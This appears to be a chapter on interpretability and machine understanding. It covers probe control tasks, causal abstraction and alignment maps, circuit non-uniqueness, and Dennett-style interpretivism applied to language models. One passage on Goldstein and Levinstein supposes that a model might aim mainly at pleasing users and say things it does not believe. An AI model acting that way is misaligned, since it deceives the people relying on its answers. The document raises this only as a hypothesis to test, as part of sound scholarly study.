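Researchers build their own probes and interventions, and a tool with enough freedom can produce a success by itself. Suppose each activation in a layer consists of 4,096 numbers, and we record the activations for 1,000 words. We then toss a coin for every word and label it 1 for heads and −1 for tails. To fit these labels, a linear probe needs a list of 4,096 weights, w, such that

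w · hᵢ = yᵢ for every i from 1 to 1,000,

where hᵢ is the activation for the i-th word and yᵢ is its label. This gives us 1,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are in general position, meaning here that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution however the coins landed. The probe will label all 1,000 words correctly, and it could have done the same for any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings.

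The same probe would be right about half the time on new words, because the first 1,000 tosses don't help predict the next one. A perfect fit to the words used to train a probe is therefore no evidence about the network, and only the probe's performance on new inputs is informative.

### Random labels as a control

New sentences mostly contain old words, so a probe can do well on them by remembering the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes gain in this way. They trained probes to read part of speech, using 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they made up a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. "Waltzes" might always have tag 17, for example, whether it was a noun or a verb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so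 a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows some of their results as percentages. The untrained layers in the last row received ELMo's trained word vectors but had learned nothing about context.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
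| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones. In a harder test, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. As a control, they assigned each word one of three arbitrary rules, such as "always choose the last word". A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on grammar and 93.0% on the arbitrary rules.

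These results matter for the claim that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. If a probe has simply learned that "waltzes" is usually a verb, it will label it a verb even in sentences where the network has correctly registered a noun, and the mistake would be the probe's. Hewitt and Liang found something similar when they looked at individual errors. The more flexible probe often labelled "Systems", in the name of a company, as a plural proper noun. They suspect that the probe itself combined one sign that a word is plural with another that it is a name.

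Low selectivity doesn't show that the network lacks the property, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Random tags are easier to learn when an activation clearly identifies the word, and how clearly it does so depends on the network. Hewitt and Liang similarly suggest that word identity may be easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which would explain why the first layer has higher accuracy but lower selectivity.

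Researchers still use control tasks, and the best ones target the specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

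### Matching a network to an algorithm

A probe can't show that a network uses the information it contains, so researchers turned to interventions. Causal abstraction uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

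To see whether a model works this way, we also run it on a sentence that names the giver first, such as "Ana and Tom found a coin. Ana gave it to". We then perform an interchange intervention, which means taking the variable's value from the coin sentence and putting it into the run on the mango sentence. The algorithm now has the names Juana and Kristi and the value "first", so it outputs "Kristi". If the model carries out the algorithm, it should also switch to "Kristi", even though Kristi is still the giver in its text.

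We can overwrite the variable directly in the algorithm, but in the model we first have to find it, using a reversible function φ called the alignment map. This function turns an activation h into a list of numbers, φ(h), of the same length, in which certain positions are assigned to the variable. We apply φ to the activations from both sentences, copy the numbers in those positions from the coin list to the mango list, convert the result back into an activation with the inverse of φ, and run the model's later layers on it. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

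The choice of φ reflects an assumption about how networks store information. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, the variable must occupy particular neurons, whereas a rotation allows it to lie along any directions in the activations. The standard method, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the model's answers after interventions match the algorithm's. Researchers then score φ on held-out pairs of inputs.

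### Why a perfect match always exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between a network and every algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
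- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The first step of the proof is to choose φ so that each number in φ(h) takes a different value for every input sentence. One number is then enough to identify the sentence, and anyone who knows the sentence can work out the value of any variable in any algorithm.

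An interchange mixes numbers from two sentences, so it normally creates a list that no sentence would produce. We can therefore choose freely which activation that list stands for. For the mango and coin sentences, the algorithm would output "Kristi", so we choose an unused activation that makes the network output "Kristi". We do the same for every other mixture. We never run out of activations, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations that lead to each answer.

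The match is perfect, but the map φ produces it. Like Putnam's labels for the states of a rock, φ has to be worked out from the result it is supposed to reveal. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, because it requires complete knowledge of both the network and the interventions.

The theorem is narrower than their summary that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Its last assumption excludes networks that can't do the task and algorithms whose answers differ from the network's. Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so networks running on them don't have uncountably many possible activations. And a map can exist even if no one is able to find it.

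### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Researchers have found such maps in experiments, even in networks the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues gave a small network two pairs of items and trained it to output "yes" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares the items in each pair and then compares the results fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With a flexible, non-linear map, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated a location. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

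They then tried the algorithm for the mango sentence on the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training they tested.

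A random network contains a scrambled copy of the sentence but no variable for who gave what to whom. The alignment map φ can unscramble that copy and apply the rule itself. The interventions were supposed to solve the problem with flexible probes, but the same problem recurs in the alignment map.

Flexible maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for the matching task stores the whole first item and does everything else in a single step, and its score stayed around 50% with every map. By the theorem, a map exists in the ideal case, and further tests suggested that the trained network's activations did contain the first item. Sutter and colleagues think their map wasn't powerful enough, so this low score, too, seems to reflect the map rather than the network.

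### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a network that solves its task can pass the tests in too many ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or" for two inputs. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and then that they aren't both true. Another is to check for the first without the second, check for the second without the first, and see whether either check succeeds. The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for explanations of how it worked.

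They began with circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers isolate to explain what it does. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates whose outputs followed from their inputs, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. The count excludes relabellings that only swap "true" and "false", which would turn AND into OR.

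When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two. Both fitted, and they found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point about causal abstraction in general that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable.

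The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a larger network completely, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

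Some of these explanations may be compatible. An aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines uses both in normal flight. Similarly, several of the 85 circuits could be at work in the network at once. But this doesn't resolve the conflict when two explanations interpret the same units as different gates.

This is a problem for Egan as well as for those who think a real relation fixes content. She expects several glosses, but the theory proper, which includes the algorithm, is supposed to limit them. If thousands of algorithms fit the evidence, something must also limit the theory. The evidence for the network that adds modulo 113 is better, since researchers also worked out how its weights carry out the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues show only that isolating circuits and matching answers under interventions isn't enough to identify a single algorithm.

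### Readable features in a random transformer

Researchers often look for features like our rain feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from many units called latents, only a few of which can be active at once. A language model then reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description such as "text about rain". Researchers score the description by how well a language model can use it to tell which words activated the latent.

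Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder for interpretability. The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the largest size. A control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

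The descriptions of latents in random models can be accurate. A random network turns the word "rain" into much the same pattern each time, so a latent can respond to that word and be correctly described as "the word 'rain'". Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The usual score doesn't measure this difference, though it matters for the rain feature, which was active for "We ran in from the garden, soaked", a sentence that doesn't contain the word "rain".

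A latent that detects the word "rain" carries information, so the random model does contain something to find. But the model doesn't succeed at predicting text, and the information therefore can't explain any such success. On Harding's criteria and Shea's theory, the latent doesn't represent rain or even the word "rain".

### Allowing only linear maps

One remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, which rules out the construction in the theorem. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence that networks encode information linearly, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned some of the task.

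The restriction to linear maps is based partly on the network itself, since each layer of a transformer begins with linear operations. But non-linear operations follow, and a network could rely on quantities that no linear map reveals. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for "black" and "white" would have wrongly concluded that the Othello network didn't keep track of the discs. A linear map is a fair test of what the next operation can use directly, but it is mainly a convenience when used to test for everything the network represents.

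*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps, too, can join causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With more flexible linear maps, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because the real variable may be present in a non-linear form, but it also recommends harder tests.

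*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) further restricts its definition of a representation by allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such maps can't magnify a faint trace into a strong signal. The precaution is sensible, but the network's own weights may magnify faint traces, so the limit would need checking against those weights.

### Charging for complexity

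We could instead allow complicated maps but count their complexity against them. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a version of this for probes, based on the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations. To send the results of 1,000 coin tosses, we need 1,000 bits. The linear probe that fits them perfectly saves nothing, because we need just as many bits to specify which of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings it produces. Suppose instead that half of 1,000 words are nouns and half are verbs, and that a probe labels 90% of each correctly. Once the recipient has the probe, we need about 469 bits to correct its errors. The probe therefore shortens the message if we can describe the probe in fewer than about 531 bits.

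Applying this approach to alignment maps shows how a network changes during training. Before training, the largest Pythia model needed a deep map for a near-perfect score, but later in training a map with one or two layers was enough. The scale stayed the same, so the change must have come from the model. Training seems to have made the information about the giver easier to extract.

The network doesn't determine how much an extra layer of φ must improve accuracy to be justified. Sutter and colleagues regard this as central to their dilemma, and note that the earlier debate about probes never settled it. We also choose how to measure complexity, since "mine" is simple for one kind of probe and "black" is simple for another. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the options to a single explanation even in their tiny networks, and they ask why we should reject a completely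 different explanation because it has one more unit.

### Testing on unseen inputs

The coin-toss probe fails on new words, and a bad alignment map sometimes fails on new inputs too. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. The near-perfect scores came from new sentences with familiar names.

This shows that the test has to differ from the probe's training data in the right respect. A probe that has memorized words can still pass a test on new sentences if they contain the same words, so the test needs new words. Gurnee and Tegmark applied the same idea to their maps of the world by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. The researcher chooses what to leave out, so the remedy partly depends on guessing which shortcut the probe might take, but after that choice the result doesn't depend on what is convenient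 for anyone.

Success on new inputs can rule out memorising, but it doesn't show whether the network or the map computed the property. With enough examples, a powerful map, like a powerful probe, could learn to compare the names in a sentence, and it would then succeed on new names even with a random network.

### Comparing with a random network

We can check whether a result comes from the tool or the network by using the same tool on a trained network and a random one. If the result comes entirely from the tool, the two scores should be about the same. By this standard, a score of 100% with the eight-layer map is no evidence about a trained Pythia model. Gröger and colleagues made a similar comparison when they shuffled the captions to correct their alignment scores.

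This remedy relies less on the interpreter, because the tool has the same freedom with both the trained and the random networks, so any difference in the results must come from the networks. But we still have to decide what counts as random. Heap and colleagues found that random networks gave results closer to those of the trained models when their weights had the same mean and spread as the trained weights than when they used the models' original starting weights. If they had tested only the starting weights, the trained models would have looked more distinctive.

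Nearly equal scores are also hard to interpret. A linear probe read part of speech from ELMo's second layer with 96.6% accuracy, and from untrained layers with 96.3%. But the probe was much worse at learning random tags from the second layer than from the untrained ones. This suggests that it relied less on recognising words there and more on something that training had added, so the similar scores may understate what the second layer had learned about grammar. A random baseline is therefore more informative alongside a control task, such as learning random tags, than alone.

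### Predicting new interventions

In the standard method for causal abstraction, researchers use gradient descent to adjust φ so that interventions have the predicted effects, then score it on more interventions of the same kind. The Othello experiments were a harder test because Li and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board. They didn't adjust anything to make the network choose moves that fit the board after a square was altered.

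We could test an alignment map the same way. Suppose we train φ until changing the giver in the mango sentence changes the next word from "Juana" to "Kristi". We then hold φ fixed, make the same change, and let the model continue with a sentence about who no longer has the mango. If the model keeps track of the giver, the new sentence should fit the change. If φ had only learned to produce the right name in one position, we would have no reason to expect the new sentence to fit.

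The limit here comes mostly from the network, since its own later layers produce the new answers without using φ. The limit isn't absolute, because the theorem would apply again to a larger task that included both sentences. A researcher who kept adjusting φ after each failure could always recover a perfect score, so the predictions count only if the researcher makes them before seeing the results.

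Researchers also disagree about what success would show. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation is still useful if it lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the two sides want different things from an explanation. Answering Harding's question about BERT requires more than control, because a pathway that was idle when BERT processed "waltzes" can't explain why it got the sentence wrong.

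If two explanations agreed about every possible intervention, no experiment of this kind could distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Egan could accept both explanations, as she does with contents, but someone who thinks a real relation fixes content would have to find a difference elsewhere or accept that the two descriptions mean the same thing.

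## Is it enough for understanding that a model can usefully be treated as understanding?

Thousands of explanations can fit one small network, and interpretivism offers a way to tell whether a system understands something without knowing which explanation is right. On this view, a system understands something if treating it as understanding that thing explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

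### The intentional stance

Dennett's "True Believers" (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without looking inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs are true. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will capture an undefended queen without knowing anything about its program.

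Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by taking the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). His claim is about the system as a whole, unlike Egan's gloss, which describes states inside a system.

Dennett argues that this standard doesn't count everything as a believer, because treating something as a believer has to give us new predictive power. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but we already knew that without attributing beliefs to it.

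Dennett accepts thermostats as believers of the most minimal kind. If we say a thermostat "wants" the room to be 20 degrees and "believes" it is at 17, we can predict that it will turn on the boiler. But "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as much. It is also hard to say what the thermostat's beliefs are about, since the same device could control the water in a tank if it were attached to a float. As we give a system more senses and more things it can do, it would work in fewer environments, and the intentional stance becomes more useful. Dennett thinks there is no point at which real belief begins.

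### When is a pattern real?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea of usefulness more precise. A bit map describes a picture by listing every dot. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

One of his illustrations uses rows of ten black dots followed by ten white ones, with varying amounts of random noise. A bit map of a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We could instead state the rule, which might take 100 bits, and then list the dots that break it. The table shows how many bits this second description takes on average.

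| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Bits in total | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 173 | 727 |
| 10% | 422 | 522 | 378 |
| 25% | 730 | 830 | 70 |
| 50% | 900 | 1,000 | none |

The pattern is faint but real with 25% noise, but the rule is no help with 50% noise. Tyler Millhouse's six images of a checkerboard, which Geometry Matters reproduces, show the same effect with ordinary file compression. Each image is 65 KB before compression. The clean board shrinks to 1 KB, images with increasing noise shrink to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest doesn't shrink at all.

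This test excludes Putnam's rock. The traffic-light labels form a perfectly regular sequence, but describing the rock with them also requires a key that matches each label to a physical state. The key needs a new entry every minute, so the description is no shorter than a list of the states themselves.

Attributing beliefs works much better for describing people. In "True Believers", Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that he could have placed the same order on a different phone, by letter or in person, with the same effect on the market. The description "he wants to buy the shares" covers all of these cases.

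When we apply the compression test to language models, the result depends on what we count as the data. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett is concerned with one particular set of data. If we only want to reproduce its statistics, even random noise is easy to compress, because we can imitate a series of coin tosses by tossing a coin. Attributing to a model the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia lets us predict which city it will name, but not its exact words.

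Dennett also accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a complicated rule with few. If both predict well, he thinks no further fact settles which pattern is right. Interpretivism therefore avoids triviality but leaves some indeterminacy, as Egan's view does.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle described a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook in English. People outside pass him stories in Chinese and questions about them, such as whether a customer who stormed out after being served a burnt hamburger ate it. The man treats the characters as meaningless shapes and follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running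 a program is never enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

An interpretivist can say that the man's behaviour would then show two patterns. Suppose someone hands him a note in Chinese saying that the building behind him is on fire. His written answer in Chinese expresses alarm and asks whether anyone is inside, but he stands there calmly. If we treated him as a single person who understands Chinese, we would expect him to turn round. We predict his behaviour better if we attribute two sets of beliefs, one for his answers in Chinese and one for everything else he does.

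Dennett also distrusts the intuition behind the example. A man with slips of paper is easy to picture, but rules that could handle any question about any story would have to draw on vast knowledge of restaurants, manners and people. Working through them by hand might take years for each answer.

Neither reply would persuade Searle. He doesn't dispute that the answers are predictable, but he denies that understanding consists in being predictable in this way. The Chinese room doesn't show that interpretivism gets any prediction wrong, so the remaining dispute is whether understanding also requires something else, such as a conscious grasp of what the words mean.

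### A machine that contains every conversation

Ned Block's 1981 look-up machine is a more difficult case. Only finitely many typed conversations can take place in an hour, and Block imagines that programmers have listed all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence came from the programmers.

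Interpretivists often reply that nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. If the judge can choose from 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the machine would need answers to 10⁶⁰ different sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because if understanding were a pattern in behaviour, any machine with the right behaviour would understand, however it worked.

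Dennett's compression test doesn't exclude Block's machine either. "It believes that Canberra is the capital" would be an excellent summary of millions of its entries. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems, and Block's machine is probably the clearest example. An interpretivist can accept that the machine understands, or can add a condition about how a system produces its answers. Adding the condition seems more sensible, but the interpretivist then has to give up the idea that behaviour alone is enough.

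The example matters less for actual language models. At 16 bits each, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 10¹² bits, far too few to store a table of conversations. Such a model must produce most of its answers in a way that needs less storage, though not necessarily by understanding.

### Do language models act on beliefs?

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretivism to cases in which a language model uses a new name to refer to something. They think beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of the model's implementation do, whereas attributing such attitudes to an apple would explain nothing about its behaviour. Anyone who gives interpretivism some chance of being true should therefore become more confident that models have beliefs. This conclusion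 is modest, and it leaves open how well such attitudes explain models' other behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. On their account of interpretivism, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Someone who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe it will rain, or she may want to return the umbrella to a friend and have no opinion about the weather. We can settle on an interpretation only by looking at many actions together, so a system needs stable dispositions to act as well as accurate internal states.

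One objection is that a chatbot only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some language models control robots, and that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT-3 play the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other, the responder, refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. This is suggestive, but earlier text always affects what a language model writes, and we would need to know whether the change helped the model achieve anything.

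The version of their paper published in 2026 considers coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files. Such an agent may write a plan, change several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to do. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

- The agent's goals come from a user's instructions.
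- Each session starts without memories of earlier ones.
- Training may produce a patchwork of habits that depend on the prompt, with no clear order among the agent's goals.

Where the goals come from seems unimportant, since employees also get goals from other people. The lack of memory is not decisive either, because someone with amnesia can have beliefs during a conversation. The patchwork of habits is a more serious problem, because it would make the agent's behaviour harder to predict from its supposed goals.

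Goldstein and Levinstein likewise think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a small change of wording changes the answer, it is hard to see what the model believes. They suggest two possible responses. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

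Both responses could save any interpretation from any evidence. We can explain a surprising answer by inventing another agent or another lie, just as we can always add an entry to the key for Putnam's rock. The compression test shows when such an explanation is worth adding. If a model wants to please its users, its answers should move towards any opinion a user expresses, including on subjects we haven't tested yet. If they do, one extra goal explains many changes that would otherwise look like noise.

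### Chalmers's proposal: a log of thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking for a system's beliefs and goals in its computational workings as well as its behaviour. The project goes back to the 1970s, when Donald Davidson asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis asked the same question but let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers would allow facts about a network's weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. An interpreter who knew all this could tell Block's machine from one that works out its answers.

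The aim is a "thought log", a running list of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be active whether the system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log must also distinguish beliefs from goals, because a system may believe that banks often refuse loans to a certain group without having the goal that they do.

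Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better than a thought log. But the description may be too complicated for people to follow, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons or show what many different cases have in common.

He also answers the complaint that models are too unreliable to believe anything by pointing out that people give wrong answers too. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, it plausibly has a false belief, and if its answer changes with the prompt, it may have no settled belief on that question. This seems right, and it means we have to assess the evidence question by question or subject by subject.

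Chalmers suggests a broader class of "generalized propositional attitudes" to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat could have these attitudes. It may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, without believing or desiring anything in the ordinary sense. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models in terms of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He assigns these to virtual entities tied to a conversation and its memory, which resembles the idea that each conversation involves a separate agent.

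Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define belief, but offers the definition as a stipulation instead of a theory. So we can say that a model quasi-understands haiku and make all the same predictions as if we said it understands them. This leaves open only whether quasi-understanding lacks anything that understanding has, which is what Searle and Dennett disagreed about.

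### Two ways to explain understanding away

Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street examine two strategies that sceptics use against claims about machine minds. One, the robustness strategy, is to look for failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, we suspect she has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model with a given ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of them, we should become less confident that the ability explains its successes.

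Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have another cause. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens instead of ten letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with a riddle about a surgeon who says "that boy is my son" after the boy's father has died in a crash. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead.

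These examples are a good reason not to infer much from isolated failures. But they don't support the claim that a model understands if it fails often and across many tasks, because an interpretivist has to add each failure to the description as an exception. With enough exceptions, describing the model as understanding is no longer simpler than describing its behavior without that assumption.

The etiological strategy appeals to causes instead of failures. Sceptics may argue that a model is only multiplying matrices or predicting the next token, so understanding is superfluous as an explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues name the Chinese room as the classic example of such an argument about computers. They reply that we don't usually think an account of someone's neurons competes with an account of her reasons, so a sceptic must explain why the two kinds of account compete for a language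 model. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction of the next token and a reasoning task.

They add that "it predicts the next token" fits whatever the model does, so it can't be used to predict which tasks the model will fail. Explaining the model's answers by a specific ability does allow such predictions. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. If a model uses an ability to keep track of what people believe when it answers that Sally will look in the basket, it should also do well on other tasks that need this ability. They accept that the sceptic's explanation is stronger for a model's reports of conscious experience, since the training data are full of such reports.

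Other sceptics argue that models have the wrong history for understanding. Bender and colleagues, for example, say that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict their words or satisfy their preferences, and that nobody has established which histories understanding requires.

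Their modest position treats people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to models as evidence that models have beliefs, though further findings could overturn it. This evidence seems weak on its own, because people also ascribed thoughts to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. More importantly, the position holds that there are plausible and fairly undemanding accounts of belief, such as Fodor's, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. If a model meets Fodor's conditions, they would say it has "F-beliefs". Unlike Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, F-beliefs are supposed to be genuinely mental, even if human beliefs involve more. The position is compatible with interpretivism but doesn't depend on it.

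### Explaining a haiku and recognising one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. The title refers to the story of Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues represent an understanding of a concept as a function that classifies each possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The understanding is correct if the function classifies all of them correctly. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways. For example, someone might think that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a "keystone", are therefore enough to tell whether a person understands a concept correctly. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a model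 may answer every keystone question correctly and still misclassify other definitions or examples. In that case, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of the model.

The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. In a separate consistency test, each model wrote examples and non-examples and then judged its own work in a new query. The table gives the percentage of wrong or inconsistent answers, without the doubling that Mancoridis and colleagues apply to some scores so that guessing counts as 1.

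| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then identified them as not rhyming. It is hard to think of a belief about rhyme that would explain all three answers.

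We can quantify this with Dennett's test. If half the examples are genuine, predicting a model's verdict on one of them without any theory takes 1 bit. If we assume that the model understands the concept, we still need 0.85 bits per verdict to correct our predictions, because 27.5% of classifications are wrong overall. The assumption therefore saves only 15%, whereas it would save 86% if the model were wrong 2% of the time. So understanding was a real but weak pattern for these models and tasks.

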